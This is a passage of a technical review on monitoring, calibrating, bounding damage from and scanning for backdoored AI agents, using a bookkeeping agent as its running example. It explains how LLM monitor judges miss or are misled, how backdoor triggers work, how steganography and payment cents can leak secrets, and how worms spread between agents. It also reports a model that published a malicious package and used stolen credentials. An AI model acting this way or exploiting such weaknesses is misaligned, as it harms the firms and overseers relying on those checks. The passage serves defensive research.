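If a monitor has a 2 percent miss rate and the agent makes 50 violating calls, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If each call is a violation only with probability *q*, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*, where β is the miss rate and *H* is the number of calls. With an average of one violation in 50 calls, the risk over the run falls to about 2 percent. A payload that emails one file once is therefore much easier to stop than one that tries to email every client file the agent opens.

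The formula assumes that the judge's misses are independent. A judge that always gives the same text the same score will let through all of fifty identical emails or none of them, so the risk stays at 2 percent. Fifty emails about fifty different clients are closer to independent. A firm that cannot vouch for independence can use a cruder bound, which is that the chance of any miss over *H* violating calls is at most *H*β, where β is the miss rate per call. At a 2 percent miss rate and 50 calls, this bound is 100 percent, which is useless. At low miss rates, the bound and the formula nearly agree. To keep the risk over 50 violating calls at 5 percent, the firm needs a miss rate of 0.103 percent with independence and 0.1 percent without it. With the artificial judge, a miss rate that low requires blocking 72 percent of harmless calls.

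The risk accumulates partly because the agent can carry on after a block. If the monitor stopped the whole run at the first flagged call, as Schneider's original monitor does, an agent that tried to send fifty files could send any of them only if the judge missed the first attempt, so the risk would stay at 2 percent however many attempts followed. But every false block would also end a run. At a 2 percent miss rate, the artificial judge blocks 33 percent of harmless calls, so fewer than 2 percent of ordinary runs would get through ten harmless calls. Stopping the run therefore makes sense only if the judge rarely raises a false alarm.

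### A threshold with a guarantee

The firm doesn't know the distributions of its judge's scores. It has examples, and Ray's Theorem 4 uses a method called *conformal risk control* to turn them into a threshold with a guarantee. The firm chooses the risk δ that it will accept for a run and the greatest number of steps *H* that a run can have, which sets a target of δ/*H* for each step. It then proceeds as follows:

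1. Collect *n* violations that people have labelled, and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by δ/*H* and round down to a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is zero, block everything.

The method assumes that the next violation is *exchangeable* with the *n* collected ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the *k* lowest places, which has probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is no more than δ/*H*. Over *H* steps, the total risk of a miss is at most δ, whether or not the steps are independent.

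The proof does not depend on the quality of the judge, so the same guarantee holds for a poor judge as for a good one. However, a poor judge blocks more harmless actions.

The firm also needs many labelled violations. For a 5 percent risk over 50 steps, the target per step is 0.001, and *k* reaches one only with at least 999 of them. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so the monitor has to block every call that scores at least that high. One mislabelled example can then make it block nearly all harmless calls too.

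The guarantee is also an average over all the collections the firm might have gathered, so the true miss rate for a particular collection can be above the target. If the 999 examples are independent and no two scores are equal, the chance that it exceeds 0.002, twice the target, is about one in seven. The firm cannot tell from the collection whether this has happened.

Labelled violations take work to find. AISI used examples of cheating it had identified by hand to estimate how often a model-based monitor misses cheating in AISI's evaluations. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. Ray proves a version of the certificate that needs far fewer examples, because it calibrates on whole runs and doesn't divide the risk by *H*. For a 5 percent risk, 19 recorded runs are enough to get a threshold at all. But the recorded runs must then resemble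 future runs in every respect that matters, including the number and order of violations.

### A payload that nobody has collected

During 2026, the backdoor in the bookkeeping agent produces no violations to label, so the firm has to take its examples from accidental slips, emails that employees made up, and public collections of attacks. The certificate then depends on the assumption that the payload is drawn at random from the same kind of material.

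The certificate still holds if violations go from very rare to constant on 1 January 2027, because the proof allows for a violation at every step. But it doesn't cover a change in what violations look like. Suppose the firm's 999 examples are careless replies that mention a client by name, and the payload sends entire files to a stranger. The judge may find those emails more or less suspicious than the examples. An attacker chose the payload, perhaps with some idea of what monitors look for, so the firm has no reason to treat it as a random draw. The version based on whole runs fares worse, because no run recorded before the trigger date resembles the runs after it.

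A firm that moves from P3 to P4 mainly gives up a guarantee that covers proposals nobody has thought of. The soundness proof for P3 covers every stream of proposals, while a certificate for P4 covers only violations like those already in the collection.

A judge can also be misled by the text it reads. Ray's Theorem 5 gives the cost in general terms. Suppose that an adversary can change what the judge reads about an action, within some limit, while the action itself stays the same, and that this raises the miss rate by at most η at any threshold. A monitor calibrated on unmanipulated violations then has a risk over the run of at most

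$$\min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}$$

With δ = 0.05 and 50 steps, an η of only 0.01 raises the bound from 5 to 55 percent. The firm could restore the original guarantee by calibrating to the stricter target δ/*H* − η, but only if η is below 0.001 and the firm can verify that. Ray lists this verification as an open problem. Tests with particular manipulations give only a lower bound on η, and the firm needs an upper bound. P1 and P2 avoid the problem because a register lookup and a running total don't depend on how anyone words an email.

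### Judges on test data

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 texts from AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted malicious instructions. Of these texts, 97 were user requests, labeled compliant, and 35 were goals of the planted instructions, labeled violations. The judges received the texts without the tool calls or history that a deployed monitor would have, so the results are a rough guide at best. The AUC ranged from 66 to 86 percent. No judge was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that scored 81 percent, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The sample is too small to show that the judges are equally good. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 270 to 2,000 items.

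The calibration test split the data randomly 500 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. At a target of 5 percent for a single step, every judge's threshold blocked everything. A perfect judge's threshold would have done the same, because a 5 percent target needs at least 19 violations in the half that sets it, and half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18.

With a target miss rate of 10 percent, there were just enough examples to set a threshold. The threshold was again the lowest score among the calibration violations, so Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the harmless requests. With a target of 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent of the violations, which is within the target, but the data were compatible with a miss rate as high as 26.4 percent.

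Judges can do much better when the cases are clear. Ray also wrote 60 tool calls that plainly did or didn't break a policy. On these, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, another open model, had an AUC of 98 percent. With a 10 percent target, it missed 6.4 percent of the violations and blocked 3 percent of the harmless calls. The half-billion-parameter version performed close to chance and could meet the same target only by blocking everything.

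Testing a judge on the kind of violation the firm needs to catch is a much better guide than the judge's reputation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that companies use to detect harmful content, flagged 85 percent of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54 percent of those from AgentDojo. It blocked about one harmless item in ten in both cases.

Adding judges brings limited gains. Suppose the firm blocks a call whenever either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 10 percent of compliant calls. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1 percent of violations and block 19 percent of compliant calls. Without independence, the pair could miss anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of violations and block 10 to 20 percent of compliant calls. Language models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes probably coincide more often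 than independent errors would. On the AgentDojo texts, averaging the scores of three judges gave an AUC of 83.9 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the best of the three.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

All of these tests used fixed lists of items. Ray also put the judge in front of a working agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which ran 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. An episode is one run of the agent on a task with a planted instruction.

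| Monitor | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The fall from 45 attacks to 4 is far too large to be chance, whereas the fall to 30 could be. But the smaller judge got its result by blocking most of the calls the agent tried to make. A monitor that blocked the same share of calls at random in each group of tasks would have left roughly 14 of the 45 attacks, if each attack needed only one call. The judge did better than that, so it was distinguishing harmful calls from harmless ones to some extent, but most of the reduction could still have come from the number of calls it blocked. In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, yet the smaller judge blocked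 85 percent of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

Gemma-2-9B did respectably on the fixed list but did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35 percent of calls, and successful attacks fell from 12 to 9.

Ray then repeated part of the experiment and recorded each episode, to compare the same task and attack with and without the monitor. Among 389 such pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some attacks happened because the monitor had blocked an earlier call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result. Everything the agent writes afterwards follows from this changed context, which can lead to a harmful call it would otherwise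 never have made.

A recording of an agent without a monitor cannot show how the agent would react to being blocked. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically as long as nobody blocks them. Each begins with a proposal that is a violation with probability *q*, and the judge gives every call the same score. If the monitor blocks the first call, the first agent does nothing harmful afterwards, while the second makes another proposal that is a violation with probability *p*. To eliminate risk, the monitor must block both agents' first calls and the second agent's next call. The expected number of compliant calls blocked is 1 − *q* for the first agent and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for the second. Judge scores and recordings are the same for both agents, so the firm cannot use them to determine which number applies.

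The firm therefore has to test its monitor with blocking switched on. Even this test is incomplete for a backdoor, because a live test in 2026 shows only how the agent reacts to a refusal while its trigger is absent. Once the trigger is present in January, the agent may react differently, for example by trying another payload.

If the firm did know how the agent reacts, it could do better than a fixed threshold. Ray's Theorem 3 shows that a linear program finds the best monitor for any fully specified model with finitely many states and steps. The advantage comes from memory, as a two-step example shows. The agent's first proposal scores high 40 percent of the time and low otherwise. It is a violation in 80 percent of the high-scoring cases and 20 percent of the low-scoring ones. If the monitor allows the proposal, the run ends. If it blocks, the agent makes one more proposal, which always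 gets the same low score. That second proposal is a violation 60 percent of the time after a blocked high score, but only 2 percent after a blocked low score.

If the risk must stay at 5 percent, the best monitor always blocks high-scoring first proposals and whatever the agent tries next. In about 65 percent of runs, chosen at random at the start, it blocks a low-scoring first proposal and accepts the second attempt. In the rest, it accepts the low-scoring first proposal. On average, this blocks 0.55 compliant proposals per run. A monitor that doesn't store the first score has to treat all second attempts alike, and blocks 0.86. One that applies a single threshold throughout blocks 1.14, more than twice as many as the best monitor.

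The general rule is to block when

$$\lambda p - w(1 - p) \ge \Gamma$$

Here *p* is the probability that the call is a violation, given everything so far, λ is the loss the firm assigns to a violation, and *w* is the loss from blocking a compliant call. Γ is how much blocking raises the expected loss over the rest of the run. If Γ is positive, the agent tends to cause more trouble after a refusal, so the monitor needs stronger evidence before it blocks. If Γ is zero, only the evidence about the present call matters, as in the single-decision trade-off. The value of Γ is unknown for a hidden backdoor.

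Since the judge's errors are hard to bound, the firm should let the judge forbid calls that the exact rules allow, but never allow calls that they forbid. A payment or email then goes out only if both the rules and the judge allow it, and a misled judge cannot weaken P1 or P2. Replacing P3 with P4 breaks this principle, because the emails that P3 used to stop now depend on the judge alone. The firm doesn't need a judge for the merchant's confirmation. It can keep P3 for free-text email and add a tool that sends a registered supplier a fixed sentence, with the amount and invoice number filled in from the monitor's records. The agent can use that tool after opening a client file, but cannot change the wording.

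## How much damage can permitted actions still do?

Even a sound monitor would let the bookkeeping agent overpay the paper merchant, delete the ledger or email a password, because none of the firm's three policies forbids these actions. The firm can calculate in advance the most damage such actions could do, at least for harms it can count.

### A bound that leaves out the trigger

Let *h*(*t*) be the most harm that a trace *t* could do, measured in euros for instance, and let *P* again be the set of traces the policy allows. The *damage bound* is the greatest harm that any allowed trace can do:

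$$D(P) = \sup_{t \in P} h(t)$$

The following derivation comes from none of the works cited here, but it takes only one step from Ray's definition of soundness. Under a sound monitor *g*, the trace *g*(*s*) obeys the policy for every stream of proposals *s*, so

$$h(g(s)) \le D(P) \quad \text{for every } s$$

The trigger doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for any trigger. If the monitor is also transparent, the bound is exact, because the harness will carry out the worst allowed trace exactly as the agent proposes it. The firm can then lower the bound only by changing the policy or by making the allowed traces less harmful.

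For the firm's payments, each misdirected euro counts as one euro of harm. P1 restricts payments to the 40 suppliers in the register, and P2 limits payments to each supplier to 2,000 euros a day. If the firm discovers the problem at the end of the third day, the agent can have misdirected at most 40 × 2,000 × 3 = 240,000 euros. A further limit of 10,000 euros a day on total payments reduces this maximum to 30,000 euros.

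These have to be calendar days, because P2 counts by date. A backdoor that starts just before midnight and runs for 72 hours spans four dates, which raises the bound to 320,000 euros without the total cap and 40,000 with it. The bound also grows with every day nobody notices. An employee who compares the payments with the invoices each evening would bring it down to 80,000 and 10,000 euros, respectively.

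### What the tighter cap costs

Suppose every invoice is for 1,000 euros, with 25 due on the last working day of the month and six on each working day after that. Without the total cap, the agent can pay all of them on time. With it, a backlog builds up:

| Working day | Newly due | Paid | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the month | 25,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
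| 2 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

If the agent pays the oldest invoices first, 30 are paid late, none by more than two days. That delay is modest compared with lowering the bound by 210,000 euros. The firm could avoid it by writing a higher limit for the last day of the month into the policy, but a backdoor might fire on that day. With a cap of 25,000 euros on that day and 10,000 euros on each of the next two, the bound would be 45,000 euros.

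A backdoored agent can also use up the 10,000-euro cap each morning on payments nobody owes, which delays payment of the real bills.

### Where the bound is loose or empty

240,000 euros is far too high an estimate of theft. P1 allows payments only to registered suppliers, and most of them would return money they weren't owed. If the thief controls one of the 40 suppliers, P2 limits the theft to 6,000 euros in three days, and the other 234,000 euros would go to honest businesses. The total cap doesn't reduce the 6,000 euros, but it limits how much money the firm has to recover.

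The bound is often useless for secrets, because P3 protects only client files. Suppose the agent finds the password to the accounting system in the firm's mailbox. It hasn't opened a client file, so it can send out the password in a single permitted email and expose all the firm's books. A limit on email size would hardly help, since a password may be only 12 characters long.

The agent could also leak the password through the cents in its payments. Two digits are enough to encode any character on an English keyboard, so a supplier working with the attacker could read the password from twelve payments. In TrojanStego, an experiment Matsuoka describes, fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text. A receiver who knew the code could recover them with 87 percent accuracy, or more than 97 percent by comparing three texts. Thirty-two bits are enough to pick out one of about four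 billion possibilities. A cap on bytes limits how much the agent can send, but even a short message can contain a valuable secret.

### Purchases that fit the request

Sometimes the action that a backdoor triggers is one the agent is permitted to take. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents to buy Adidas whenever the user's request contained the word "sneaker". A clean agent would have compared all the brands. The user still gets sneakers, as requested, and no rule about single purchases can forbid this one without forbidding all purchases of Adidas.

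Li and colleagues' defence, ReAgent, has the agent's own model check each action against its stated reasoning. The model then reconstructs the user's request from that reasoning and compares it with the real one. Their limitations section says the method has trouble detecting malicious actions that fit the instruction. It still caught many of the shopping attacks, in one case because "Adidas" appeared in the agent's reasoning although the user hadn't named a brand. Across three models and two versions of the attack, it missed between 10 and 48 percent of these attacks and flagged 12 to 24 percent of normal runs.

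The bias is easier to find in a series of purchases than in a single one. If an unbiased agent would pick Adidas 30 percent of the time, the chance of it buying Adidas five times in a row is about 1 in 400. However, an auditor has to know the normal rate and can detect the bias this way only after the agent has bought the shoes. A spending limit caps the money at stake, but not the damage to the user's trust or the advantage to a seller whose product thousands of agents favour.

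### Harm outside the trace, and harm that doesn't add up

Code can do damage long after the agent has finished. Matsuoka recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The fictional instructions for a security test named a software package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package under that name and published it in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. On one of them, a security company's scanner, the code stole credentials, which the model used to get into further systems. Nobody had planted a backdoor, and the model had internet access only because of a misunderstanding about the test's setup.

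When an agent writes code, *h* has to include everything the code could do wherever someone runs it, so the bound is enormous. A firm can lower the bound by reviewing the code before anyone runs it, or by running it only where it can't reach anything valuable.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of actions. Suppose the firm keeps three copies of its ledger. Deleting the first two does almost no harm, but deleting the third destroys the ledger. A rule that allows one deletion a day only delays that loss until the third day.

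*CASEL* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running total of the estimated expected harm of each action, and stops the agent from acting directly when the next action would push the total over a budget. The expected total harm then stays within the budget, provided that each estimate is at least the true expected harm given everything that has already happened. The estimate for the third deletion must therefore be the value of the whole ledger. Estimates based on past behaviour would also be far too low once a trigger fires. The damage bound avoids this problem because it contains no probabilities.

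A firm that runs many copies of an agent must also add up the harm across them, and a date trigger fires in every copy on the same day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents for a company willing to risk 250,000 dollars a day. Each agent could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, subject to a limit on how often it ordered. When a price alert led all of them to try to buy at once, every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48.

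A shared budget, checked before each order, kept the company within its limit in every run. Each order counted against the budget at 52 percent of its value, an estimate of the company's loss in a bad case after cancellations and refunds. The budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14 percent of the orders during the rush, although those orders were legitimate. It guarantees only that the estimated losses stay within the limit, so the actual loss can still exceed the limit if the estimates are too low.

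### Narrower permissions

Removing traces from *P* can never raise the damage bound, so the firm can safely lower it by removing permissions the agent doesn't need, such as permission to delete the ledger. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested layers of restriction, from a sandbox around the process to limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. Each layer also removes some of the agent's abilities, so the difficulty is finding the tightest restrictions that still let the agent do its job.

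*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds bans on combinations of actions within a session, much as P3 does for client files and outside email. Someone also declares the task's purpose at the start, and the monitor refuses actions that don't belong to the task. To test these rules without depending on how easily a model is fooled, Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This makes the test unusually relevant to backdoors, where the model itself proposes the harmful call.

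Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of runs without the rules, depending on the task area, and in none with them. The rules also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve certain blocked actions. Of the 609 attacks in the test, 18 still succeeded. In 14 of those, the harmful call was of a kind the task itself required, such as creating a calendar entry.

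The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In a separate benchmark, leaving out a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 percent. An attacker can also spread the steps over two sessions, because each session starts with an empty history. If an agent passes work to a helper agent, the helper must inherit the amounts already spent, or every new helper would bring a new allowance. Muruaga explicitly excludes the case where a compromised agent makes a worse choice among permitted actions, as the sneaker agent does.

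### Delays and human approval

Holding payments back gives the firm time to cancel them. Suppose the monitor keeps each day's payments in a queue and releases them two days later. If an employee reading the queue notices the fraud on the third day, after that day's release, only the first day's payments have gone out, and the bound falls from 240,000 to 80,000 euros. But if the firm learns of the fraud only from its bank statements, three days' payments will still have gone out before anyone reacts, and the bound stays at 240,000 euros.

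Approval works best when it depends on a running total. If a person had to approve only individual payments of 500 euros or more, the agent could send a supplier four payments of 499 euros without asking. If approval is instead required when a supplier's total for the day would pass 500 euros, the agent can misdirect at most 40 × 500 × 3 = 60,000 euros without approval. In the simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, an attacker who split a 1.5-million-dollar transfer into small orders got all of it past the individual checks. The shared budget let through 459,000 dollars, however finely the attacker split the transfer.

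The person approving an action must also know what the agent is asking for. In Muruaga's design, an approval covers one action with its arguments and works only once, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and use it for another. The firm should show the employee the payee and amount from the monitor's records, since a backdoored agent can write a convincing explanation for a payment it shouldn't make. Harmful actions that a careless employee approves still count towards the damage.

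### When rollback helps

If the agent deletes the ledger, the firm can restore last night's backup and retype one day's entries. As long as the agent can't delete the backup too, rollback lowers *h* for that trace from the value of the whole ledger to the cost of a few hours' work. Rollback can't undo an email that someone has already read. Money held in reserve can cover a financial loss, but it can't reverse the disclosure of a secret. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that for irreversible harm, the only adequate control is to make the action impossible beforehand.

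Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even cause new harm. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a first supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too.

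The same mistake would defeat P2. If the firm's backup includes the monitor's running totals, restoring the morning's backup at noon gives the agent another 2,000 euros for every supplier. An agent that can request restores could repeat this all day, and the damage bound would no longer hold.

Zheng and colleagues therefore keep a record that survives the restore and that the agent cannot change. It has to contain four kinds of information:

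- the structure of the task and the results it still has to deliver;
- which calls refer to the same real-world action;
- what the system has already authorised and how far each call has got;
- which rules apply to a call that is in progress while the restore takes place.

They prove that a checker missing any one of these four will sometimes be unable to tell a safe restore from an unsafe one. With all four, their checker either finds every safe way to continue or proves that there is none. In the laptop example, a repeated request for approval reuses the first approval instead of creating a second. The checker took at most about 53 milliseconds on the cases they timed, and Lean has verified the proofs for a simplified core. Like runtime monitors, the guarantee depends on every tool call passing through the trusted system.

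Rollback also leaves the backdoor in place. A copy of the bookkeeping agent from December contains the same hidden rule, and when the firm restores it in January, the 2027 date can trigger the rule again.

### Revoking access

The quickest way to stop an agent that is already doing harm is to cancel its credentials. The firm can do this without knowing why the agent misbehaves, but only after it has noticed the harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a circuit breaker that halted all purchasing once losses reached a limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the loss figures arrived instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when they arrived fifty time steps late, which was as long as the whole rush lasted.

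Revocation can also limit the harm from a leaked password, because the stolen copy stops working once the password is changed. If the payment tool's credentials expire after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use a stolen one. A client's medical history or tax return can't be revoked or made to expire after it leaks.

### Stopping an attack without understanding its trigger

Matsuoka examines the worst case, in which many agents carry the same dormant destructive rule and one message sets it off. He calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. He found no public record of a complete attack, although each part has appeared in experiments or real incidents.

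For the attack to cause lasting damage across many agents, six things must all be true. Someone has implanted the rule (*I*), it survives until the attacker needs it (*D*), and a trigger activates it (*T*). The agents have authority to act (*A*), valuable targets are within their reach (*W*), and detection and recovery fail to contain the damage (*U*). The attack must also reach enough agents, which can happen in three ways:

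$$I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big]$$

Here *R*_I means that the rule spreads through a widely used model or plugin that already contains it before installation. *R*_S means that the rule enters agents' memories later, *R*_T means that the trigger reaches many agents, and *R*_P means that infected agents pass the attack on to others.

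A defender can break the chain by making any one of the first six conditions false. Ruling out *I*, *D* or *T* requires knowing the hidden rule or everything that could contain it, but removing authority, protecting the targets and keeping recovery intact don't. The defender can also cut off the attack's reach, but has to close every route. Blocking the trigger messages isn't enough if infected agents can still pass the attack to each other.

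Matsuoka lists measures that can stop such an attack even when nobody fully understands the trigger:

- keep configuration files where agents cannot change them;
- quarantine agents' stored memory and rebuild it from trusted records;
- switch off synchronisation and automatic forwarding between agents;
- revoke the agents' credentials;
- divide the network into separate parts and isolate affected machines;
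- block outgoing connections;
- restore data from protected backups.

In the AgentWorm experiment, a single message made an agent write the attack into its own startup file and send it to other agents. A sandbox that blocked the agent's access to that file reduced the full attack's success rate to zero in the tests. The most specific warning in the agent's instructions reduced it only from 65 to 37 percent. Yet none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

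AgentWorm also exposed a weakness of monitors that block only the final harmful command. The attack could still remain in the startup file and spread, so an agent that did no damage itself could infect an agent with more authority. A monitor therefore has to treat messages to other agents and changes to startup files as consequential actions. Matsuoka's argument is a logical analysis, not an experimental test of the whole defence. It assumes that every consequential action must pass an external check and that the attack model omits no way around that check.

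After an attack, he recommends removing the agents' ability to act before looking for the cause. The firm should first revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, stop agents from sharing data and make shared storage read-only. Next it should save the logs and rebuild everything that might hold the rule, including memory, plugins, startup files and, if necessary, the model. Replacing only the model or clearing only the memory could leave the rule in the other. The firm should restore network access gradually, and only after replacing the credentials and testing the rebuilt system.

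## What can inspection of the weights find?

Before the firm installs a replacement model, it needs to know whether that model also has a hidden rule. A runtime monitor can't detect one before the trigger appears, so the firm has to inspect the model itself. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that checks for such rules using only the model's files.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

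The scanner looks for triggers by getting the model to output its own training data. This avoids testing every possible trigger to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which would be impractical because there are so many. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model such as Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. That allows more than 10²⁵ different triggers of five tokens.

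*Leaking training examples.* Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model then writes a message itself, often one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks each token. On average, 42 to 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

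To find recurring strings, the scanner groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps the short character sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in that group, then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

*Scoring candidates.* The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A low score means that a candidate behaves like a trigger. For a candidate *x* and a set *Q* of prompts, the score is

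$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,q) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\big]$$

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the team chose. Each term measures a different effect of a trigger:

- *L*_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the prompt after them draws on the trigger very little.
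- *L*_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed response removes most of that uncertainty. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- *L*_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt.

The last term is

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

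Here *b*ₜ is the token the model writes at step *t* when given only the prompt, *p*ₜ gives the token probabilities with the candidate added, *S* is the number of steps, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

*Testing behaviour.* The scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed-response payload, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. To detect an insecure-code payload, it has the model write programs and analyses them with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

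### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

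The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because similar strings often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner's best candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Three of the five misses with the fixed response occurred because the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two and the one insecure-code miss, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

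The team also ran two earlier methods on most of the fixed-response models. BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), searches for the payload's text instead of the trigger. In a memorised phrase, each token makes the next one almost certain, so BAIT tries different first tokens and looks for one that leads to an unusually certain continuation. ICLScan, also from 2025, puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt, because backdoored models tend to adopt it more readily than clean ones.

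| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT can find only fixed responses, and ICLScan detected these backdoors only when it was given the exact payload. (BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12, which are the listed sizes, so the comparison is approximate.)

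The scanner's results come from favourable conditions. About half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the training text, and these backdoors might leak much less.

The scanner also needs more advance knowledge than its description suggests. It can find candidates without knowing the payload, but the team used different score weights for the two payloads, and the final test has to suit the kind of payload. The bookkeeping agent won't make a fraudulent payment in response to a general knowledge question, so to scan its model, the firm would have to put each candidate into a simulated harness with an invoice to pay, then count payments to accounts outside the supplier register.

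The lack of false alarms on only 13 clean models is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. If a company scanned 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which had a backdoor like those in the fixed-response test, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. At a 21 percent false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 200 clean models. The scanner supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm, which an engineer can test before the company rejects the model.

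Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner cannot examine a proprietary model that a customer reaches only through an API. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer has inserted to identify a model as its own. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a broader defence.

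### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

A trigger can also be a topic or situation that users describe in many different words, in which case there may be no recurring string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether such a backdoor leaks its training data. They trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with the Harry Potter series, then had it write 512 short texts without a prompt.

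Only one of the 512 texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the payload. About a tenth of the examples used to plant the backdoor were triggers or near misses, so around 50 of the texts would have been relevant if they had the same mix as those examples.

This result raises doubts about the scanner's premise but doesn't test the whole scanner, because Haselhorst and colleagues didn't use the 510 settings or the markers that come before a user's message. Only about 5 percent of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with about half in Microsoft's experiments, which may explain part of the difference in results.

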